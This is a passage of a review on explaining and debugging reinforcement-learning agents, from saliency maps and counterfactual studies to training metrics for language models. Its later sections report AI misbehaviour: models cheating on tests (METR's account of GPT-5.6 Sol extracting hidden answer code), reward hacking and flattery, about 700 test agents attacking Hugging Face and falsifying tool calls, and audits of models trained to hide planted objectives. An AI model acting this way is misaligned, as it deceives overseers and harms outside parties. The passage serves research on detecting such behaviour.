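J(π) is the expected return of the new policy, π₀ is the original policy, and k sets how strongly the search penalises changes. The search repeatedly runs the new policy to estimate its return, then adjusts the policy. If the target return is far from the original policy's return, the search periodically replaces π₀ with its current policy. When the target is the highest possible return, the calculation matches that of TRPO, a training algorithm from which PPO developed. The explanation is the difference between the original and new policies.

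Suppose a corridor robot waits for only 1% of carts and earns an average of about 5.3. An engineer asks for the smallest change to its policy that would raise this average to 5.6. The robot already takes the fastest route when the doorway is clear, so it can improve only by avoiding carts. The new policy waits for about 48% of carts and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence between the two policies averages only about 0.004 nats over the robot's observations, but comparing them observation by observation shows the engineer where the original policy fails.

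This works because the fault reduces the return. For the highway driver, more frequent collisions went with a higher return, so asking for a better return wouldn't necessarily produce a safer driver. Several changes may also be equally small, and the search will find only one. The result shows how the agent could improve, but not why it learned to act as it does.

### Making a behaviour the target

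The proposal by Rachum and colleagues, BXRL, would let researchers direct these methods at a behaviour such as the highway driver's collisions. It defines a behaviour measure as any function m that turns a policy into a number:

$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R}$$

where Π is the set of all possible policies. In most of their examples, the number is an average over a fixed set of observations D. For an action a, it can be

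$$m(\pi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{o\in D}\pi(a\mid o)$$

This measures how often the agent would take an action in a chosen set of situations. Because the observations are fixed, the measure doesn't change just because the agent goes to different places. Researchers can also calculate it without running the agent, and can compute its gradient.

If D contains observations of the empty doorway and a is waiting, the careful robot scores 1 and a robot that waits only for carts scores 0. A measure can also compare two situations:

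$$m(\pi) = \pi(\text{wait}\mid\text{cart}) - \pi(\text{wait}\mid\text{clear})$$

The safe robot scores 1 and the backwards robot scores −1, although their ordinary action frequencies were the same. The careful robot, which always waits, scores 0.

For the highway driver, Rachum and colleagues chose six observations from just before collisions. The driver had steered left in two, steered right in two, and accelerated in two. They measured the average probability that it would repeat these actions, plotted how this changed during training, and offered the measure as a test case for future methods.

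They then worked out how to adapt three existing methods by replacing each one's target with m. The table shows their suggestions applied to the careful robot's habit of waiting at an empty doorway.

| Method | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Data attribution | Which experiences made the robot more likely to wait there? |
| Shapley values | How much does knowing each feature add to the probability of waiting there? |
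| Counterfactual policy | What is the smallest change to the policy that would make it wait there half as often? |

Rachum and colleagues show that these adaptations are mathematically possible but implement none of them, and there are no results yet on whether the explanations would be accurate or useful. The adapted methods would also keep many of their weaknesses. Attribution would still cover only one round of training, and Shapley values would still divide the credit between cues that always agree.

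The engineer may learn little from the counterfactual version. Return depends on the policy through everything that happens in the environment, so the change that would raise it can be surprising. But this measure is calculated directly from the probability of waiting at an empty doorway, so the smallest change that lowers it will mostly be to wait less there. The side effects of that change would be more interesting. If the network couldn't stop waiting at empty doorways without also starting to hit carts, that would suggest it doesn't clearly distinguish the two situations.

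The choice of observations determines what the methods explain. If an engineer used only observations with a cart, the careful robot would score 1 for sensible waiting, and the explanation would not cover its useless waits. Rachum and colleagues give a subtler example, in which overtaking is measured by how likely a driver is to change lanes 20 metres behind another vehicle. A driver that overtakes just as often but changes lanes at 10 metres would get a misleadingly low score. The set might also contain observations that never occur under some policies, and the actions those policies choose there may be arbitrary. Behaviours with several steps, such as pulling out, accelerating and pulling back in, are even harder to express as a single number.

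In the warehouse, researchers could measure the probability that a robot takes action 0 when it meets a loaded teammate in a corridor. If MAPPO robots do wait there, data attribution might then identify the experiences that taught them to. It could not directly test whether replay buffers prevented the Q-learners from learning the same thing, because the method of Hu and colleagues applies to updates made from a fresh batch, not from a replay buffer. The measure also has no useful gradient for a Q-learner that always takes its highest-rated action, since a small change in the weights usually leaves the action unchanged.

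### Looking inside the network

Most of the methods so far consider only the network's inputs and outputs. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes a little further by measuring how blurring affects an internal layer instead of the network's action scores. The best-tested internal analyses try to identify what the activity in a layer represents and then change that activity.

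*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent had learned by trial and error and had no built-in procedure for planning ahead. The experimenters trained probes, which are simple linear models that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the level, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These predictions were more accurate than those of similar probes given only the picture of the level.

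This showed that the network contained information about its future route, but not that it used the information. To test whether it did, the experimenters changed the network's internal activity to represent a different route, and the agent generally followed the new one. This is stronger evidence about what the agent relies on than a saliency map provides, because the experimenters predicted a specific change in behaviour and then produced it.

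The approach requires a good guess about what to look for. This was easier in Sokoban because routes consist of moves between squares and the agent's network stores its internal activity in a grid that matches the level. Probes could test whether a warehouse robot represents its teammates' routes in a similar way, but its network may not have a layout that matches the warehouse.

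## Do explanations help people find an agent's faults?

Changing a network's internal activity can show what an agent relies on, but an explanation helps with debugging only if someone can use it to work out what is wrong. To test this, researchers show people explanations and ask them questions about the agents. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) showed people short videos of agents playing a game. They chose the clips using statistics about as simple as action frequency and entropy, so their experiment is also evidence about what simple measurements can contribute.

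### Videos chosen by simple statistics

Their program records how often an agent visits each state, how often it takes each action there, and its estimate of the state's value. From these records it picks out moments a person might want to see, including the states the agent visits most or least often and those where its choice of action is unusually certain or uncertain. The program measures this uncertainty by dividing the entropy of the agent's recorded actions in a state by the maximum possible entropy.

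The program also looks for favourable states, whose value is at least as high as that of any state that followed, and adverse states, whose value is no higher than that of any state that followed. Finally, it finds the most likely path from an adverse state to a favourable one. In the corridor, a summary of infrequent states would include the cart, which averages do not show.

Sequeira and Gervasio trained three Q-learning agents to play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then jump across a river on floating logs to reach a lilypad. The best agent reached level 4.6 on average. The second averaged level 2.0. It could see cars from further away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. The third never finished the first level. Its penalty for dying in the river was 10,000, twice the reward for reaching a lilypad.

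They recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of video summary, with the three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds, and none showed the score. Participants said where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

The table shows how far the answers differed from the agents' actual performance, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference). The last two columns concern how the three agents compare.

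| Clips shown | Where the best agent needs practice | Where the cautious agent needs practice | Who reaches higher levels | Who needs more help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Favourable states | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Adverse states | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
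| Both | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Path from adverse to favourable | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Summaries showing only frequent states or only infrequent ones badly misled people on at least one question, but summaries mixing the two gave a fairly accurate picture on all four. Mixing favourable and adverse states worked about as well for comparing the agents, but not for judging where the best one needed practice. The summaries with one clip of each kind were longer, yet people judged the agents poorly from them and felt least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused people.

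Before comparing answers with performance, Sequeira and Gervasio used softmax to convert both into Boltzmann distributions. As with action counts, this can turn a small difference into a large one, so the table is better evidence about which summaries misled people than about how badly they misled them.

### The agent that feared water

According to Sequeira and Gervasio, none of the summaries conveyed the limits of the agent with the large river penalty. This finding is partly a result of how they scored the answers. They based the correct answer to the question about practice on how many times an agent had died in each part of the game, leaving out lives lost by running out of moves. Over 2,000 test games, cars killed this agent 3,604 times and the river never did, because the agent did not jump. A participant who correctly said that it needed practice on the river would have been marked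 wrong.

Their scores for overall ability had a different problem. These scores compared the spread of people's answers with the spread of the agent's results, but the agent's results had no spread because it lost all three lives on the first level in every game. Any normal variation in the answers would have produced a score close to the worst possible. The reported scores were between 0.98 and 0.99 for every kind of summary.

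A few numbers would have shown the fault more directly than the videos. The agent regularly reached the grass beside the river, never died in the water and never reached a lilypad, so it evidently wasn't trying to cross. No participant saw these numbers. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding measures of performance to the videos, partly because people tend to assume that an agent always behaves as it does in the clips.

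### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often ask people only whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. These subjective measures can show whether people like an explanation, but not whether it works. Objective measures test what people can do with the explanation, such as predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or find the change to a situation that would make the agent act differently.

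An engineer who believes the careful corridor robot stops because of carts may feel sure they understand it, but will wrongly predict that it won't stop at an empty doorway.

Objective measures have weaknesses too. Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge that an agent's next action may be easy to guess. The careful robot moves forward on 86% of its steps, so a person who always predicted "forward" would be right that often without knowing anything about the doorway. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that receives no explanation. They also warn against explanations that contain the answer, for example by mentioning the action a person has to predict.

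The Frogger study meets much of this standard because it compared people's judgements with what the agents did, but it had no group without an explanation. It also illustrates why confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. Participants' average confidence hardly varied between most kinds of summary, although some summaries misled them far more than others.

### Do saliency maps add anything?

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested HIGHLIGHTS summaries with and without saliency maps. These summaries show moments when an agent's action values differ widely. The researchers trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One received the normal game score as its reward, another was rewarded only for power pills, and the third lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

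The study divided 133 people into four groups. Two groups watched clips chosen at random from each agent's games, and the other two watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. One group in each pair also saw a saliency map on top of the picture. Participants compared the agents two at a time and chose the one they would prefer to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if that agent scored more points. They also selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones.

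| Clips | Saliency map | Chose the better agent | Points for naming important objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | no | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | yes | 71% | 2.55 |

People who watched random clips without maps did little better than guessing when they compared agents. HIGHLIGHTS helped significantly with both tasks, but its advantage in comparing agents was too small to be reliable when both groups had saliency maps. The maps made no significant difference to either score. There was weak evidence that the maps improved people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies, mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pacman.

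Fewer than a third of the explanations people gave for their answers mentioned the maps. In pilot studies, some agents' maps highlighted many areas because the agents hadn't yet learned which information was important, but some people thought these agents were good because they seemed to be considering more information. The method used to make the maps may also have made them less helpful. Huber and colleagues found that their maps depended too little on the network's final layers to distinguish well between the reasons for different actions.

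This fits earlier results. Huber and colleagues describe two studies in which saliency maps gave no clear advantage in predicting what an agent would do. In one of them, Anderson and colleagues had more success with reward decomposition, which divides an agent's expected reward by source. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) therefore replaces the saliency maps with this method. Saliency maps may be more useful for other purposes, such as learning from a strong agent's moves, which is a different task from noticing its mistakes. *Explain Your Move* (2019) reports that people found its more focused maps easier to interpret in chess, and Gyevnar and Towers cite it for measuring how well people solved chess puzzles with the help of such maps.

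Huber and colleagues used an objective test, but a developer can normally choose the better agent by looking at the scores. The experimenters had to black out half of the screen to stop participants from doing this. The question about important objects is closer to debugging, because it can't be answered from the score. Two of the researchers, who knew how they had rewarded the agents, provided the answer key. Knowing the rewards is a sound basis for judging an agent's goal but a weaker one for judging which objects it responds to.

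A simple measurement also improved the explanations. HIGHLIGHTS originally compared the value of the best action with that of the worst, but this worked poorly with Pacman's nine actions. Huber and colleagues counted the agents' actions and found that two of the three agents were clearly biased against some actions. These agents had rarely tried those actions, so the actions' estimated values could be arbitrarily low. Huber and colleagues therefore compared the value of the best action with that of the second best.

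### The agent that couldn't see its own ship

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) reports the clearest success. The experimenters trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens. They hid the ship from one agent throughout its training. That agent still scored almost as many points as the normal one, so nobody could have detected the fault from its score.

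The researchers had difficulty finding a fault that people wouldn't notice just by watching the agent. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time hiding behind barriers.

Their explanations showed a frame from the game beside an altered version in which the agent would take a different action, with the differences highlighted. A neural network generated the altered frames. For the agent that couldn't see its ship, the ship stayed in the same place in every altered frame, because moving it would not have affected the agent's choice.

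Sixty people who were not machine learning experts first watched each agent play a full game. The experimenters told them that one agent had a faulty sensor, and asked which one and what it couldn't see. Half then studied 20 of these explanations. The other half saw the same frames, each paired with the most similar real frame (as measured inside the agent's network) in which the agent had acted differently.

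| Explanation | Found the faulty agent before | Found it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% |
| Similar real frames | 63% | 47% |

In the group with generated frames, nobody identified the missing object after watching the games, but 60% did after the explanations. Guessing among the four possible objects would have been right about 25% of the time, so this is good evidence that the explanations helped people diagnose the fault. The other group had the same amount of practice, so practice alone probably didn't cause the improvement.

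The real frames were often very different from the originals. Some showed the ship in a new position, which hid the fault people were looking for. The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but it was certainly not an improvement. Even so, the paper claims in one place that both kinds of explanation helped significantly. All 60 participants said they had found the explanations useful, so researchers who asked only for opinions would have concluded that both methods worked.

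*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) repeated the Space Invaders case with another method of generating frames. Neither method moved the ship for the faulty agent, but both sometimes moved it for the normal agent. A developer who saw only a few frames for the normal agent, all with the ship unmoved, could wrongly conclude that the agent was blind to the ship.

The task was also easier than real debugging. Participants knew that exactly one agent was faulty and chose the missing object from a list of four. Since they never judged a pair of healthy agents, the results don't show how often the explanations would make people see faults that aren't there.

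The faulty agent's policy entropy was very low early in the game and higher later. A graph of entropy might therefore have helped people tell the agents apart, but it would not have shown them that the ship was the missing object. The experimenters used entropy only to choose which frames to explain.

### Agents in unfamiliar places

A fault may appear only in situations that an agent doesn't normally encounter. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can anticipate such faults. They trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid world. It usually failed when it started from a different room.

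Participants watched ten videos. One group saw random runs from the familiar room, and another saw runs from that room containing the states where the agent's policy entropy was lowest. For the third group, a separate program steered the agent to a random place in any of the four rooms, then let it continue on its own. Afterwards, participants saw the agent in an unfamiliar room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next.

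Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. People who had seen the agent in unfamiliar places were right 36% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had seen low-entropy states and 4% for those who had seen random runs. The last two groups did far worse than chance, probably because one of the wrong videos showed the agent succeeding. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere. Accurate videos of an agent's ordinary behaviour can apparently give people false expectations about what it will do elsewhere.

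The result is fragile because each group had only ten people, and 36% is barely better than guessing. In a second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given starting point. The three groups were right 63%, 64% and 69% of the time, and these scores did not differ significantly. The agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, a person who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, which is more often than any of the groups.

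### Identifying an agent's goal

In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) trained agents to pursue different goals in Ms. Pac-Man and asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

Participants received four kinds of explanation: a video of the agent making a similar decision in the past, showing where that decision led; a language model's summary of the rewards the agent expected at each of its next steps; a saliency map; and a plain description of the action the agent was about to take. Towers found that explanations of what the agent expected to happen were significantly more effective than the alternatives. People also preferred them, so the subjective and objective results agreed in this case.

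The plain description of an action is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a simple measurement against a fuller explanation. Gyevnar and Towers suggest using a description like this as one form of the "no explanation" condition. But it covers only one decision, whereas action frequencies summarise thousands. If an agent pursued only power pills, for example, counts of what it ate might make its goal obvious.

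A summary of expected rewards may also come close to stating the goal, because the reward defines it. This is useful if the summary is accurate. Towers used agents that choose actions according to the actions' estimated values, so the agents' expected rewards are directly relevant to their behaviour. In an agent with a separate critic, such a summary could mislead, because the critic may predict rewards from something other than what the policy pursues, as in CoinRun.

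### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared people given only action counts or training curves with people given a fuller explanation. The Frogger and Pacman studies also removed the score from the screen. These experiments can show that one explanation works better than another, but not that explanations reveal more than the measurements a developer already has. They also don't test Khlifi and colleagues' claim, because nobody tried to find a fault using entropy, update divergence or action frequency.

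An experiment could make this comparison with four groups. All four would see each agent's return curve, since any developer would have it. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see the three simple measurements, the third would also see HIGHLIGHTS clips and generated frames, and the fourth would see everything. The participants should be people who train agents, because an entropy curve means little to anyone else. Expertise may matter for explanations too. In the Pacman study, participants with AI training compared agents better when they had saliency maps, but there were too few of them to draw a conclusion.

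The agents should include several with known faults and some with none. One could be too cautious around water, like the Frogger agent, and another could follow the opponent's paddle in Pong. The experimenters would confirm each fault beforehand by intervening on the agent, so that the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's impression. Like the Space Invaders experimenters, they would also match the returns of agents with and without faults as closely as possible.

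For each agent, participants would decide whether it had a fault, say what the fault was, and predict how the agent would perform in a modified environment. They would also propose a change to the environment that could prove them wrong. Including agents without faults would show whether an explanation helps people find real faults or just makes them more suspicious. Every group should have the same time limit, because a longer explanation might otherwise improve results only by making people think for longer.

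If each person judged one agent, the experiment would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 60% to 80%. It would need fewer if each person judged several. The experimenters should report results for each fault separately. Counts could be enough to expose the fault in the agent that avoided water but would probably reveal nothing about the Pong agent's fault. An overall average would therefore depend mainly on which faults the experimenters had chosen.

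## Does the comparison hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics, programming and tasks that take many steps. During training they track much the same numbers that Khlifi and colleagues tracked for their foraging agents, and these numbers are just as easy to overinterpret. Unlike the foraging agents, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person can read it.

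### Tokens as actions

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and a complete response is an episode. For maths and programming, the reward often comes from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code.

| Measurement for a small agent | Counterpart for a language model |
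|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Entropy over the next token, averaged over many responses |
| Update divergence | Divergence between the trained model and the starting model |
| Episode length | Number of tokens in a response |
| Action frequency | Number of tool calls, such as web searches or commands |

Average entropy hides large differences between tokens. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), words that guide or connect steps of an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", have higher entropy than other words. Models also tend to check and correct their work where entropy is high. A fall in the average could mean that a model's choice of routine words has become more predictable, or that the model has stopped producing alternatives at the points where a solution could take another direction.

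Measured entropy also depends on the choice of prompts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls faster on prompts similar to those used in training than on other prompts.

### Do models trade entropy for reward?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 openly available models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming problems. The training included no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Entropy dropped sharply at first and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

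A simple equation fitted the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. The term e^H is the model's effective number of options per token, and accuracy rises in a straight line as this number falls. When only one option is left, accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, accuracy is 40% at an entropy of 0.7 nats, 58% at 0.1 nats and 60% at zero, so a model with an entropy of 0.1 nats has little left to gain.

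Cui and colleagues fitted the constants for one family of models to the first 36 steps of training and predicted accuracy over the next 200. Their average error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming. This is a fairer test than most warning signs for smaller agents have had, because the fit did not use the later steps. However, the equation requires the entropy at each later step, so researchers can calculate only the ceiling in advance. The equation also cannot predict whether a run will fail, only where a healthy run will level off.

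A close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy, because two curves that both change quickly and then level off will usually fit each other well. Cui and colleagues also derived an explanation for the fall in entropy. For one type of policy-gradient update, the change in entropy at a given point in the text is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a\mid s),\,A(s,a)\big)$$

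where η is the learning rate and A is the token's advantage. The covariance is positive if the tokens that the model already favours tend to be the better ones. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.8 and an advantage of 0.5, and the only alternative has a probability of 0.2 and an advantage of −2. The covariance is 0.55, so with a learning rate of 0.1, entropy falls by about 0.055 nats. If the less likely token were the better one, with the signs of both advantages reversed, entropy would rise by about the same amount.

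On this account, falling entropy may be a by-product of rewarding answers that the model already tended to give, rather than something higher accuracy requires. Cui and colleagues found that standard ways of keeping entropy up, such as an entropy bonus, did not solve the problem. Performance improved and entropy stayed higher when they restricted updates for the tokens with the highest covariance, using two methods called Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. But these methods also change what the model learns, so either that change or the higher entropy could have caused the improvement.

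### Challenges to the entropy relation

Cui and colleagues warn that their equation may not be universal, because other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and with off-policy data. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and ranking the methods by accuracy gives a different order from ranking them by entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model solved 71.0% of a standard set of maths problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

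*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy. It also describes experiments in which entropy changed even though the estimate by Cui and colleagues implied that it should stay constant. PPO-style clipping seems to cause this discrepancy. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that clipping updates for tokens that did better than expected lowers entropy, while clipping updates for tokens that did worse raises it.

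Clipping can therefore change a model's entropy curve whether or not the model is exploring well. This is relevant to Khlifi and colleagues' suspicion that clipping held MAPPO back at foraging. However, Park and colleagues attribute the direction of the effect to how pretrained language models spread probability over tokens, so foraging agents may not show the same pattern.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) collects practical lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning. In one set of runs it describes, entropy stayed high but accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. In others, low entropy accompanied useful sharpening of the model's answers. It recommends reading entropy together with validation results.

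Entropy may be more useful for detecting faults that accuracy doesn't measure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that the models that lost the most entropy were the worst calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

### When responses hit the length limit

Response length can help explain a collapse in accuracy. In one run described in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of the maths problems at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Meanwhile, its responses grew until they reached the maximum length, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

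A response that is cut off before its final answer scores zero even if the reasoning is sound, so the fall in accuracy could overstate how much mathematical ability the model had lost. The token count doesn't show whether the model was repeating itself or working through the problem too slowly, so someone would have to read the responses to find out.

The model did not recover, probably because it had almost no successes left to learn from. In this kind of training, the algorithm typically compares several responses to the same problem, and if all of them fail, the comparison provides no information. The Q-learners in the warehouse had a similar problem. Short responses don't show that training is going well either, since *What Broke & Why* describes runs that did well early on before their response length collapsed.

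### Divergence from the starting model

Unlike update divergence, divergence from the starting model measures the total change since training began, so it returns to zero if two updates cancel out. Developers often include it in training as a penalty, so that the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

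Divergence measures how much a model has changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. Suppose the tests used to reward a programming task also accept code that just prints the expected outputs. The starting model solves the task properly in 1% of its attempts, prints the outputs in another 1%, and fails in the remaining 98%. After training, one model solves the task properly in 90% of attempts, prints the outputs in 1% and fails in 9%. Another solves it properly in only 1%, prints the outputs in 90% and also fails in 9%. Both models earn the same reward, and both have a divergence of 3.8 nats from the starting model if training hasn't changed the relative probabilities of the responses within each of these three groups.

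The penalty doesn't favour the honest model either. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

for a response y to a prompt x. If a proper solution and a cheat earn the same reward, training towards this policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. A strong penalty limits how common cheating can become, but it limits proper solutions just as much.

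Exploiting a flawed reward may require less divergence than learning something useful. If a model flatters the user in half of its responses and training raises this to 95%, the divergence can be as low as 0.5 nats. An alarm set at 1 nat would miss this change but go off for a model that diverged by more than 1 nat while learning to program honestly.

A very low divergence is more informative. If the average over complete responses is 0.02 nats, the frequency of any type of response can have risen by at most 10 percentage points on the prompts tested. But developers often report divergence per token, and 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which would allow a rise of as much as 70 percentage points.

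### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also affects the evaluation of finished models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

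| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because METR classified the same runs in different ways. Counting cheating as failure would underestimate the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats an ability to get round the test as an ability to write software. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the general trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

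A passed test looks the same whether the model solved the task or cheated, so finding out which happened requires examining what the model did. Any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success in all three estimates.

Counts of detected misbehaviour can mislead in the same way. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

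### What 700 agents wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Even these counts required interpretation, because most of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries were fragments of about 6,000 files.

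The counts measure the scale of the incident, but they don't establish whether the agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, wanted to steal the answers or had some other motive. To investigate this, the investigators had AI systems analyse the records, including the written reasoning, of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. About 60% seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring program worked, and about 30% in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many agents were already confident that their own task was impossible.

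The difference affects how to prevent similar incidents. If the agents had mainly been looking for answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on protecting the answer key, but that would still leave an agent with an impossible task an incentive to look for a way to deceive the scoring program. The agents' reasoning also often identified the attack as outside their task, so a misunderstanding of the rules is an unlikely explanation.

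These findings about motive are much less certain than the counts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the categories overlapped, since 97 of the 100 agents showed some interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records. The AI systems that did the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it did not faithfully reflect the causes of a model's behaviour.

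Reading the records also showed that in about 7% of them, agents had falsified some of their tool calls, so a simple count of the calls would have included actions that never happened. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious. The share of agents interested in tampering with their records also depended on the definition, from at least 20% under a strict one to about 50% under a looser one.

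### Finding a hidden objective

Investigators can't count on a model to state its objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether people could uncover a model's hidden objective. They taught a language model about errors in reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model learned to do whatever it had been taught that reward models score highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

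Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

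Every team that could look inside the network could also search the training data, so this result doesn't show that looking inside made the difference. A team with the data but not the weights would have helped to separate the two effects. The other group had only one team, which might have failed more because of its choice of prompts than because of its lack of access.

### Behavioural and internal tools on 56 models

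In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools without giving anyone the training data. They planted 14 behaviours in language models, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They made four models with each behaviour, using different training methods, and trained all 56 not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

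| Additional tool | Uses the network's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | no | 53.2% |
| Completing a response that the investigator began, with many generated prompts | no | 51.6% |
| Steering the network towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

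In the three most successful tools, a second language model generated a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same three techniques succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than chat alone. Broader testing evidently mattered more than the techniques.

Internal tools helped with some models. When the experimenters planted a behaviour using documents that described it, and used the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. When they planted it using example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a correct guess, so a more capable investigator might benefit more from them.

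Sheshadri and colleagues included only models with a hidden behaviour, so the rate of false alarms is unknown, as in the Space Invaders study. They also planted the behaviours with documents and examples, rather than through trial and error with a flawed reward. They didn't give the investigator entropy, divergence from the starting model or counts of tool calls, so the experiment compares behavioural tests with internal tools and doesn't show how simple measurements compare with explanations.

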